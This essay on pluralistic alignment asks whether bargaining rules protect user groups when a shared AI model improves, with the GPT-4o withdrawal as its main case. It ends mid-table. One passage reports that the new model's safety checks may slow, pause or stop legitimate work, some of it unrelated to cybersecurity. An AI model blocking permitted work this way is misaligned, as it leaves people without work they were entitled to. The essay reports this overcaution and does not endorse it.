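Training one reward model for all groups hides their disagreement. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Half of the people value them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled comparisons, every response wins half the time against every other, so the reward model scores all three equally, even though B is the compromise. With a separate reward model for each half, maximising either the product or the minimum of the two rewards selects B.

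Separate rewards for each group raise the question of scale, because the probability that a group chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards would leave these probabilities the same, so we cannot tell from comparisons how well off a group is in absolute terms. Comparisons do set a unit, but that unit reflects how consistently the group chooses. If its members often disagree or choose carelessly, the group's rewards lie close together, even if the choice matters a great deal to them.

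### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a single model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Their objective is to choose the model π that maximises

minᵤ E[rᵤ(y, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here rᵤ(y, x) is group u's reward for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and the model's responses. The last term penalizes moving away from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the groups aren't labelled, the method alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices and refitting the reward models.

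Each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise that group's reward. So if the model is at (5, 3), group 1 can lose benefit without affecting the objective until it becomes the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025), which also deals with mixing diverse preferences, shows that the max-min objective results from taking a weighted sum of the groups' rewards and choosing the weights that make the sum smallest.

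Neither algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* puts the groups' rewards on a common scale. Comparisons don't fix the level of a group's rewards, so the group that looks worst off can depend on how each reward model was initialised or trained. The guarantee about the smallest gain then applies to the learned rewards, but may not apply to the people in the groups.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, and film reviews. Eighty per cent of the preference data came from a group that wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent from a group that wanted short ones. Training on a single reward gave positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min method gave reviews that were both positive and fairly short. The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. GPT-4 simulated the people and judged the results on 50 prompts. The table shows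 how often, in per cent, each model's responses beat those of the untrained Tulu2-7B for the first and second group in each pair.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, groups equal in size | Single reward, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

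In the last column, the smaller group's rate is below 50 per cent for every pair, meaning that this group preferred the model from before the training. With only 50 prompts, a gap of a few points could be chance, but it appears in all three pairs. The max-min model did better than both single-reward models for both groups in every pair, so no group had to lose for another to gain. But this compares training methods on the same base model, so it doesn't show what happens to the first group when a more capable base model arrives.

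Group-robust preference optimisation (Ramesh and others, 2024) has a similar aim. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, class it with max-min RLHF as a method that maximises the minimum satisfaction across groups. It seeks the model π with the largest min_g s_g(π), where s_g(π) is the satisfaction of group g. Any method with this objective has the same weakness in the case of (5, 3) and (4, 4), however it measures satisfaction.

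### Training with a Nash objective

Zhong and colleagues mainly study the Nash objective. They choose the model that maximises

(V₁(π) · V₂(π) · … · V_M(π))^(1/M),

where V_m(π) is the average reward that group m gets from the model and M is the number of groups. Since the rewards come from limited data, the method first works out which rewards are plausible for each group. It then scores every candidate model by the least favourable of them.

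A product makes sense only if the rewards are positive, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant, C₀, to every reward. The Nash rule is scale invariant, as *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes, so multiplying a group's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change its choice, but adding a constant can. For example, suppose one model gives two groups rewards of (4, 4) and another gives (9, 1.5). The products are 16 and 13.5, so the rule picks the first model. Adding 10 to every reward changes the products to 196 and 218.5, so the rule picks the second, and group 2 gets 1.5 instead of 4. The larger the constant, the more the rule behaves like one that maximises the total reward.

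In bargaining terms, C₀ determines the disagreement point. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies, and they make all their guarantees conditional on the one they fix. This matters a lot to a group that wants to know whether an update could hurt it, because the developer can't learn the right constant from comparison data, however much it collects. It would have to find out what each group would have without the model.

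Their reward-based guarantees cover only models that give one fixed response to each prompt, not lotteries over responses. They tested the method in a simulation with 3 prompts, 9 possible responses and 24 groups, which allows 729 such models. They compared it with three baselines, two of which pooled all the groups' comparisons into one reward. The new method came closest to the best possible Nash objective at every sample size, while the two pooled baselines stayed well short of it even with thousands of comparisons per group. The simulation did not include a language model, and the set of responses stayed the same throughout.

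*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* also bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per group, but never reaches zero. This affects max-min guarantees too, because the claim that the smallest gain never falls assumes that the developer finds the best option in each set. A newly trained model that falls slightly short of the best could be worse for the worst-off group than the old one. To rule this out, the developer would have to test the two models against each other before release.

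Some methods bargain over each training step instead of the finished model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out such an algorithm, which has one reward for each objective, such as helpfulness, rather than for each group. For objective m, let g_m be the direction in which a small change to the model improves that objective fastest. The update is d = α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M, and the algorithm looks for positive weights such that

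α_m · (g_m · d) ≈ 1 for every m.

Objective m gains approximately g_m · d from the step. In the equation, each objective's weight is one divided by its gain, which is the condition for maximizing the product of the gains for a step of that size.

This amounts to the Nash rule with the current model as the disagreement point. The weights are positive, so each gain must be positive too. If we treat the groups as the objectives and start at (5, 3), training would not move towards (4, 4), because even a small step that way would hurt group 1. The method also needs no common scale, because doubling one group's rewards doubles its direction g_m and halves its weight, so the update is the same.

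The protection is only approximate, because the algorithm estimates the directions from samples, solves the equation roughly and limits the weights to a fixed range. It also applies only relative to the model training starts from. A developer that builds a more capable model from scratch starts somewhere else, perhaps at (2, 2), and training that benefits everyone from there may still end at (4, 4).

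### Proportional shares

Kim and colleagues start from a population in which slightly more than half of the people prefer one response and the rest prefer another. Standard RLHF, without its penalty for moving away from the starting model, would always give the majority's response. So would Nash learning from human feedback, which, despite its name, has nothing to do with Nash's bargaining rule. It looks for a model that no other model beats more than half of the time. Kim and colleagues instead require

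π(y_k) ≥ α · w_k,

where w_k is the share of people whose favourite response is y_k, π(y_k) is the probability that the model gives that response, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the population's preferences. When α is 1, every response appears exactly as often as it is somebody's favourite.

This method defines proportionality without using rewards, so it needs no scale for comparing groups. Each group's share of the population cannot be determined exactly from the data, because different populations can produce identical pairwise comparisons. The method therefore works with all the shares that fit the data. Kim and colleagues report experiments on recommendation tasks and on language models, which they describe as tests of effectiveness and scalability.

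Proportional shares do not protect a group from losing. Suppose two equally large groups share a model with α = 1. Group 1's favourite response gives (1, 0.6) and group 2's gives (0.6, 1), so each group gets 0.8 on average. An update then adds a response that gives (1.2, 0), which becomes group 1's favourite. The model now uses it half the time, and the averages become 0.9 and 0.5. Group 2 loses because group 1 no longer prefers a response that benefited both.

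Each group does have a floor on its benefit. It gets its own favourite response at least a fraction w_k of the time, so its benefit is at least w_k times its aspiration, provided no response is worse for it than no agreement. This floor can't fall when options are only added, because aspirations can't fall. In the example, the floor for group 2 is 0.5, which is exactly what it gets after the update. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, the floor is only a twentieth of its aspiration.

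### Present state of the research

The August 2026 survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* finds that methods based on welfare and bargaining improve fairness and make it harder for one group to dominate, but that their behaviour depends strongly on the chosen welfare function. It treats diverse preferences and change over time, including changes in AI capabilities, as separate challenges. Whether a group loses when a shared model improves falls under both.

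Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose paper is also from August 2026, offer a way to treat many objectives as one kind of problem. In their framework, a developer maximises a weighted sum of people's benefits over the convex set of achievable effects, subject to limits on how much harm any person or group may suffer. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. They illustrate the consequences with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model responses and trolley problems. A developer could also require that no group get less than it had from the previous model. Each such requirement is linear, so the optimisation would remain the same kind of problem, and it has a solution as long as the old effects are still achievable.

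The experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF* and *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* did not track each group's benefit as models grew more capable. Kim and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues designed their experiments to answer other questions. So the evidence that a group can lose in this way is mathematical, and we can say little about how often it happens in practice.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether any group loses as a shared model becomes more capable. They would train a series of increasingly capable base models with the same objective and the same groups, then ask each group to compare each model's responses with those of the previous model. A win rate below 50 per cent for the newer model would suggest that the group had lost. The researchers would not need a common scale for the groups' preferences, because each group would compare only its own options. However, a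 group might slightly prefer the new responses nine times out of ten and find the tenth much worse, so the researchers would also have to ask how much each difference matters.

### A different behaviour for each group

The developer may not have to choose a single behaviour. If it can run both models, it can give the old one to group 1 and the new one to group 2, for benefits of (5, 4). This tailoring makes the feasible set a rectangle, in which every group can reach its aspiration at once. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules then choose that point, so an expansion hurts nobody. Zhong and colleagues set personalised models aside and study cases that need one collective decision. Tailoring also can't help a group once the developer has withdrawn the model it preferred.

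Groups with their own models can still conflict over the computers that run the models. Another of Moulin's examples concerns a server with 12 units of memory and 12 units of processing power. Each of Alice's tasks takes 1 unit of memory and 2 of processing, and each of Bob's takes 2 of memory and 1 of processing. The Nash rule gives each of them 4 tasks, which uses up the whole server. If the owner adds 12 units of processing power, only memory is scarce, and Alice's tasks need less of it. The Nash rule now gives Alice 6 tasks and Bob 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does the same, since Alice's aspiration has doubled from 6 to 12 and Bob's is still 6. The egalitarian rule leaves both at 4.

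The other remaining conflict is over how the model affects people who aren't using it. A hospital can't allocate kidneys according to each patient's idea of fairness, because a kidney given to one patient can't go to another. In the school, a separate assistant for each child would let both groups of parents have the setting they want. But if the children compete for the same university places, parents who chose hints might still mind that other children get exam coaching.

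### Offering several responses

A developer that doesn't know which group a user belongs to can show several responses and let the user pick. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a single model that produces k responses to each prompt for people with different preferences. The model's win rate is the probability that a randomly chosen person likes at least one of its k responses as much as the response of a rival model that gives only one. Cai and Zheng prove that some model achieves a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against every such rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general.

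The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, each of whom draws one response from a distribution of their choice. A player wins if the user prefers that player's response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same distribution and none could win more often by switching. By symmetry, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, so no rival response can beat k draws from this distribution more often than that. The limit can't be lowered, because people may like all responses equally and pick at random, in which case a rival's single response wins exactly 1/(k + 1) of the time.

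The developer therefore doesn't need a special model that composes k responses together, and can instead draw k times from an ordinary model trained for this purpose. Drawing many responses from a model trained by Nash learning from human feedback may not help. If 51 per cent of people prefer one response to every other, that model always gives that response, and the other 49 per cent see it k times. Cai and Zheng prove that the model's guaranteed win rate can stay arbitrarily close to one half, however large k is.

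The theorem also gives a minority some assurance. Suppose a fraction q of the people share a favourite response, and compare the k responses with a rival that always gives that favourite. The rival wins with these people whenever their favourite is missing from the k responses. It can win at most 1/(k + 1) of the time overall, so the favourite is missing at most 1/((k + 1)q) of the time. For a group of 20 per cent:

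| Responses offered (k) | Guaranteed win rate against any single response | Least chance that the group sees its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 4 | 80% | None |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 19 | 95% | 75% |
| 49 | 98% | 90% |

The previous model is one possible rival. If it gave one response and the new one gives four, then at least 80 per cent of the time people will like one of the new responses at least as much as the old one. But the remaining 20 per cent could be the same people on every prompt, so the guarantee would still hold if a group that makes up a fifth of the users lost from the update every time.

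A simple way to prevent this is to include the old model's response among the options. Every user can then still have what they had before, whatever the other responses are, as long as they recognise the one they like best. However, someone has to read several responses. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could predict the user's choice, but a wrong prediction could leave the user worse off again.

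A menu also protects only the person who chooses from it. If the school assistant shows a direct answer next to a hint, the pupil will often take the answer, and the parents who wanted hints are worse off than before.

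## Does greater capability only add options, or does it change other things too?

Offering the old model's response next to the new ones protects users only while the developer keeps running the old model. The guarantees for the three rules all assume that the old options remain, that each group would get the same as before if there were no agreement, and that the groups and their preferences stay the same. Releasing a more capable model can break any of these assumptions.

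### When the old model disappears

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew the older ones, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, a spokesperson said people would no longer have to pick a model for each task. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI had given no notice period, and that old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. He quoted a user who accepted that GPT-5 was meant to be better at reasoning and coding but found that the change got in the way of their work, writing that "some of us rely on 4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay".

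The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him calling the sudden withdrawal of models that people depended on "a mistake". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all paid users had GPT-4o back by 12 August, and three days later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved.

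Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's withdrawal. It said that users who wanted GPT-4o back had needed more time to move their work and had preferred its conversational style and warmth, that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now reflected that feedback, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March, four months after releasing it.

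People lost access to GPT-4o at different times, depending on how they paid for it. The dates come from the release notes and from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| How people used GPT-4o | When they lost it |
|---|---|
| Free plan | August 2025, as GPT-5 reached their accounts |
| Paid plans | August 2025, restored within days, then 13 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs in business, enterprise and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
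| Programs that call the model directly through OpenAI's API | Still available after the withdrawal from ChatGPT |

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to retire these too and let users move them to another format.

Even after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it was not quite the same option as before. From October 2025, OpenAI moved conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen a model that does not reason at length, such as GPT-4o.

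The users' reports are good evidence that some people preferred the old model, but they don't show how much worse the new one was for them. Willison said he wouldn't know how to test emotional nuance. Still, OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5 warmer suggests the complaint had some substance.

Suppose group 1 uses ChatGPT for programming and group 2 for fiction, and that the old model gives them benefits of (3, 4) and the new one (6, 2). If OpenAI offers both, each user picks the one that serves them better and the groups get (6, 4). If the new model replaces the old one, no bargaining rule can give group 2 more than 2.

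None of the monotonicity results covers this change, because the new set of options doesn't contain the old one. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still guarantee each of two groups half of its aspiration, but group 2's aspiration has fallen from 4 to 2, so its guaranteed amount has fallen from 2 to 1. The egalitarian rule would give (3, 3) with the old model and (2, 2) with the new one, so even the programmers would lose from getting a better programming model. The rule's solidarity property does cover this change, but it only ensures that the groups gain or lose together, and here both lose.

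### The cost of keeping an old model

Keeping an old model available takes computing power and staff. When OpenAI restored its older models in August 2025, it offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers because the model needed so many chips. In January 2026, OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use.

Suppose that keeping the old model would reduce group 1's benefit from 6 to 5.9. OpenAI then has to choose between (5.9, 4) with the old model and (6, 2) without it. If each group counts as one bargainer, the Nash rule keeps the old model, because the product of the benefits is 23.6 with it and 12 without it. If every user counts as a bargainer, keeping the old model doubles the benefit of each person in group 2 and reduces that of each person in group 1 by about 1.7 per cent. The Nash rule then keeps it only if group 2 makes up more than about 2.4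 per cent of users, so it would withdraw the model if group 2 were 0.1 per cent. A rule that maximises the smallest benefit would keep the old model even if group 2 had only one user.

The figure of 0.1 per cent probably understates how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI does not state which users it counted. If it counted all of them, most could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only paid plans still offered it. The count also came more than five months after the restoration, so it left out anyone who had cancelled their subscription over the change. Nor does it show how many people had come to like the new models and how many had just stopped switching by hand.

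*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users found their own ways to keep the old model in the days before its final withdrawal. OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o through its API, so people who could program or pay for another company's chat service could keep using it, but others could not.

### What a model can do and what a group is offered

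A developer can also build an ability and then withhold it from most people. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it believes can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and that access for defensive work would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to The Next Web (2026), the version for everyone else refuses to write code that demonstrates how to exploit a security flaw. Companies on enterprise plans don't get Astra until an administrator switches it on.

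OpenAI's published results for Astra's ability to write exploits come from the configuration with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI notes is not the default. The results would therefore mislead readers outside that programme about what the update offers them. In one respect, the default version gives people less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

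Most people will be glad of the extra refusals, but the safeguards also affect legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, sometimes including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Users whose work the checks interrupt lose nothing as long as they can still go back to the earlier model. If the new model replaces it, they are in the same position as the novelists in the example above.

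Giving only some groups access to a new capability need not hurt the others. Suppose a shared system gives two groups a benefit of 1 each, and an update doubles the benefit for group 1, the security teams, without reducing group 2's. The feasible set is then a rectangle with its upper-right corner at (2, 1), and both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose that corner.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can make a group worse off if a regulator calculates aspirations from what the model can do but takes the options from what the developer offers. Suppose OpenAI withholds the new ability from everyone, so the best available outcome is still (1, 1), but the regulator sets aspirations of 2 for group 1 and 1 for group 2 because the model could provide that much. The rule then requires group 1 to get twice as much as group 2. The best available outcome with that ratio is (1, 0.5), so group 2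 loses half its benefit because of an ability nobody can use. To avoid this, the regulator must take the aspirations and the options from the same set.

A group's aspiration may not push any other group below its disagreement point, so a group cannot raise its aspiration by counting what it could gain from attacking the others' computers. But an unrestricted release could make such attacks possible even if the groups reach no agreement, and the victims could include firms that have never used Astra. Limiting access can therefore protect what people would have without an agreement.

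### When the fallback changes

So far the disagreement point has stayed at zero, and a group's benefit has meant its gain over having no agreement. This convention misses a kind of loss that can occur under all three rules, so from here on a group's benefit also includes what it would have without an agreement.

Suppose two groups of parents share a school assistant. Their benefits can add up to at most 1, and each group gets nothing if the district buys no assistant. All three rules give each group 0.5. A better model then improves the assistant, so the benefits can add up to 1.2. But the same model powers a private tutoring app that group 1 likes and can afford, so group 1 would now get 0.4 even without the district's assistant. Group 2 can't afford the app and would still get nothing.

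The agreement now adds only 0.8 to what the groups would have without it. Each group could gain at most 0.8 from it, so all three rules split the gain equally, and each group gets 0.4 on top of its fallback. The outcome is (0.8, 0.4). Group 2's payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, although the assistant is more capable and every old option is still available.

The egalitarian rule guarantees that nobody loses when options are only added. This example doesn't violate that guarantee, because the set of possible gains, measured from the new fallbacks, has shrunk. The total available gain has fallen from 1 to 0.8, and each group's gain from the agreement has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. Group 1 is better off overall only because its fallback has risen by more than its gain has fallen.

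When the benefits can add up to at most c and the fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, each group gets its own fallback plus half of what remains. Group 2's benefit is therefore

x₂ = d₂ + (c − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (c − d₁ + d₂)/2.

If its own fallback doesn't change, group 2 loses whenever the other group's fallback rises by more than the total does. In the example, the total rose by 0.2 and group 1's fallback by 0.4. Other values of group 1's fallback, with the total at 1.2, give these outcomes:

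| Group 1's fallback | Group 1 gets | Group 2 gets | Change for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, group 2 loses everything because group 1 no longer needs the agreement. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules no longer guarantee that each of the two groups keeps at least half of its benefit.

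A different rule could sometimes prevent the loss. Group 1 will accept any outcome that gives it at least its fallback, so with a fallback of 0.4 it would still accept (0.7, 0.5). A district could reach such an outcome by treating the last agreement as the new disagreement point. But once group 1's fallback exceeds 0.7, it would reject any outcome that leaves group 2 with its old 0.5.

### Two effects of one change

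Gugl and Leroux split such a change into two effects. They first hold the disagreement point fixed and change only what the people can achieve together. In the school example, this takes the groups from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6), so both gain 0.1. Then they let the disagreement point move, which takes the groups to (0.8, 0.4), so group 1 gains another 0.2 and group 2 loses 0.2. Under the Nash rule, the first effect is certain to move everyone's benefit in the same direction only if benefit is almost transferable, as it is here. Even then, the second effect can help some people and hurt others.

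Gugl and Leroux apply their analysis to the taxation of married couples. If a government switches from taxing spouses separately to taxing them jointly, it changes what a couple can buy and how they divide paid work and housework. They take each spouse's fallback to be life as a single person, and the reform doesn't affect the taxes of single people. The reform therefore changes only the couple's options, so if benefit is almost transferable, both spouses gain or both lose. If the government also changes the tax rates for single people, the spouses' fallbacks change too, and the reform can help one spouse and hurt the other.

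The same distinction applies to AI. If the district improves only its own assistant, for example by adding better lesson material, the groups' fallbacks do not change. If the assistant improves because a developer has released a better model to everyone, what each group could do alone is likely to change too. The second case is probably more common, since the companies that build the most capable models sell them to many customers.

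A rule that rewards a better fallback also gives people a reason to invest in one. Suppose the total is 1, and each group can spend 0.1 to raise its fallback from 0 to 0.4, perhaps by learning to run a model of its own. The spending adds nothing to what the groups can achieve together. Under any of the three rules, the outcomes after subtracting the cost are:

| | Group 2 doesn't invest | Group 2 invests |
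|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 doesn't invest** | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| **Group 1 invests** | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4) |

Each group does better by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest and end up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Gugl and Leroux cite a 2002 paper by Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos for the general point that the more a rule emphasises the disagreement point, the more people waste on improving theirs. They raise this as a drawback of the egalitarian rule and similar rules.

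Incentives can be much better when fallbacks are fixed. Gugl and Leroux also study people who decide one after another how much to contribute before a rule such as Nash's divides the result. They prove that the outcome is efficient exactly when benefit is almost transferable. Each person's benefit then rises with the total, so everyone wants the total to be as large as possible. A group whose fallback depends on its own choices can also gain by changing that fallback, as the school example shows.

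### Losses through the labour market

AI can also lower a group's fallback. Suppose group 2 earns its living from work that a new model can do for less, and losing that income lowers the group's utility by 0.3. How much of this loss the group bears depends on whether an agreement could prevent it.

If the loss comes whatever the groups decide about the shared system, group 2 bears all of it. Its benefit falls by 0.3 under every possible agreement and without one, so its gain from each agreement is unchanged. All three rules depend only on these gains, so they choose the same option as before, and the outcome falls from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.2). A group can therefore lose its income without compensation, even under the egalitarian rule.

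If an agreement could prevent the loss, for example by keeping the system from doing this work, group 2's benefit falls by only half as much. Its fallback is now −0.3, and the formula gives (0.65, 0.35). Group 2 keeps its income, but it has more to lose from a failure to agree, so group 1 gets better terms.

Economists disagree about how much AI has already reduced young workers' chances of finding a job. A guarantee about how a shared system behaves would not cover such losses, whatever their size. A guarantee that covered those workers would have to include their incomes in the benefits that the agreement divides, so someone would have to be able to transfer income to them.

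### When preferences or groups change

To decide whether a group has lost, we have to value the old and new outcomes with the same preferences. But people's preferences can change as they use a system. Suppose some parents value hints at 0.8 and a new spoken mode at 0.6, and an update replaces hints with the spoken mode. By these values, they have lost 0.2. After a year with the spoken mode, they might value it at 0.9 and hints at 0.7, and by those values they have gained 0.2. Bargaining theory takes preferences as given, so the district can't use it to choose between the two valuations.

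The GPT-4o case has this problem in both directions. Many people who missed the model had never chosen it. Willison thinks many users stayed with the default because the list of models confused them, so some had come to prefer what OpenAI gave them. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. OpenAI had also acknowledged, in a post Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If a user preferred GPT-4o partly because they had become dependent on it, losing it may have been good for them even though it felt like a loss. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comment Willison reports, says this is ethically complicated because the model should be more careful with people who ask it for advice about their lives, but suddenly losing that advice could harm someone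 who relies on it. None of this applies to the user who wanted GPT-4o for creative work.

An update can also divide a group. Suppose two groups share an assistant's hours equally. The members of group 1 all want the same lessons, so one set of hours serves them all. When the assistant learns new subjects, half of them want French and half want physics. There are now three groups, and if each one's benefit is its share of the hours, all three rules give each a third. Group 2's share falls from a half to a third although its own preferences are unchanged. It would keep the same number of hours only if the total also rose by half.

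This also gives groups a reason to exaggerate their internal differences, since two groups get more hours than one group. Weighting each group by its number of members in the Nash rule removes the incentive. If group 1 and group 2 are equally large, group 2 gets half of the hours whether or not group 1 splits. But a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the users then gets 0.1 per cent of the hours.

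## Can a promise of no loss be combined with the other things groups want?

If groups own a system together, each may expect to do at least as much as it could with an equal share. This expectation can conflict with a promise that nobody will lose from growth, as in Moulin's server example. Each of Alice's tasks takes 1 unit of memory and 2 of processing power, and each of Bob's takes 2 of memory and 1 of processing power. The table lists Alice's tasks first. It adds the case in which the owner buys more memory instead of more processing power, the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total number of tasks, and what each person could do with half of the server.

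| | 12 memory, 12 processing | 12 memory, 24 processing | 24 memory, 12 processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (3, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (3, 6) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Utilitarian | (4, 4) | (12, 0) | (0, 12) |
| Each uses half of the server alone | (3, 3) | (6, 3) | (3, 6) |

The egalitarian rule avoids the loss Bob suffers under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but it gives Alice only 4 tasks when she could run 6 on half of the server.

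### Equal shares

No other rule can avoid this choice without wasting part of the server. Suppose a rule always lets each person run at least as many tasks as they could on half of the server. With 12 units of memory and 24 of processing power, Alice must get at least 6 tasks and Bob at least 3. Those tasks use all 12 units of memory, so (6, 3) is the only possible outcome. If the owner adds memory instead, the only possible outcome is (3, 6).

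Suppose also that neither purchase may leave anyone worse off. Bob can then have at most 3 tasks at the start, or he would lose when the processing power arrives. Alice can have at most 3, or she would lose when the memory arrives. So the rule must start at (3, 3), which leaves a quarter of the server idle although both could have had 4. Even weak Pareto optimality is therefore incompatible with the other two requirements.

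This conflict is harder to resolve than the one between the two rectangles, where a district could keep its promise by taking its history into account. Here the owner may remember that Bob used to have 4 tasks, but still cannot give him 4 and Alice 6.

Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth*, proved in general that no rule for dividing goods can be Pareto efficient, make everyone at least as well off as an equal division would, and ensure that nobody loses when there is more to divide. They also proved that efficiency and the promise of no loss conflict with the apparently much weaker requirement that nobody get more of every good than somebody else. The server example can't illustrate this second conflict, because the egalitarian outcome gives Alice more processing power and Bob more memory. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, adds that monotonicity is very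 restrictive when combined with efficiency and the absence of envy, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share.

A partial guarantee is possible. Suppose the owner promises each person at least a fraction f of the tasks they could run on half of the server. After the extra processing power arrives, Alice must get at least 6f tasks. These take 6f units of memory and leave enough for Bob to run at most 6 − 3f tasks. If the extra power must not leave Bob worse off, he can't have had more than 6 − 3f tasks before, and the same limit applies to Alice. But any outcome that uses up the memory or the processing power of the original server gives one of them at least 4 tasks. So 6 − 3f must be at least 4, which means f can be at most two thirds. The egalitarian rule reaches this limit, since 4 is two thirds of 6.

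If the owner insists on full equal shares and wastes nothing, one of the two purchases must reduce somebody's tasks by at least a quarter, because a person with at least 4 tasks falls to 3. Under the Nash rule the loss is exactly a quarter, but it can be larger when needs differ more. If each task takes 1 unit of one resource and 10 of the other, and the owner multiplies the supply of one resource by ten, the same argument shows that either somebody loses at least 45 per cent of their tasks or 45 per cent of the original server is idle.

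Whether Alice has a claim to half of the server depends on who owns it. If she and Bob bought it together and either can take their half and leave, the disagreement point is what each can do with their half. That point moves from (3, 3) to (6, 3) when the processing power arrives, and even the egalitarian rule picks (6, 3). Bob loses because Alice's fallback has doubled, just as group 2 lost when the other parents could buy a private tutoring app. If a school district owns the server and lends it to both, neither has an obvious right to half, and Bob's objection to losing a task looks stronger.

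### Computing clusters and unbroken blocks of time

Engineers who run shared computing clusters have had to choose between these properties in practice. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule in *Dominant Resource Fairness* that gives users equal shares of their dominant resources and makes those shares as large as possible. A user's dominant resource is the one of which they take the largest share. On the original server, Alice and Bob each get two thirds of their dominant resource. With the extra processing power, each gets half, and the outcome is (6, 3).

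Dominant resource fairness is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with benefit measured in tasks. A user alone on the cluster could add tasks until their dominant resource ran out, so their share of that resource equals the fraction of their aspiration that they reach. The rule therefore gives everyone at least as many tasks as an equal share of the cluster would, but it can leave someone with fewer when the cluster grows.

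*Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) argues for the Nash rule, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' task numbers. This rule would not have protected Bob either. The Nash rule and dominant resource fairness differ in what people can gain by lying. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The Nash rule gives A about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6. If B claims to need 2 gigabytes per task, the Nash rule gives B 1.8 tasks. Dominant resource fairness gives A 3 tasks and B 2, whether or not B tells this lie.

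Equal shares cause trouble again when people need an unbroken block of time. The proof in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* uses an example that we can read as bookings on a shared system, which at first is open for four hours:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
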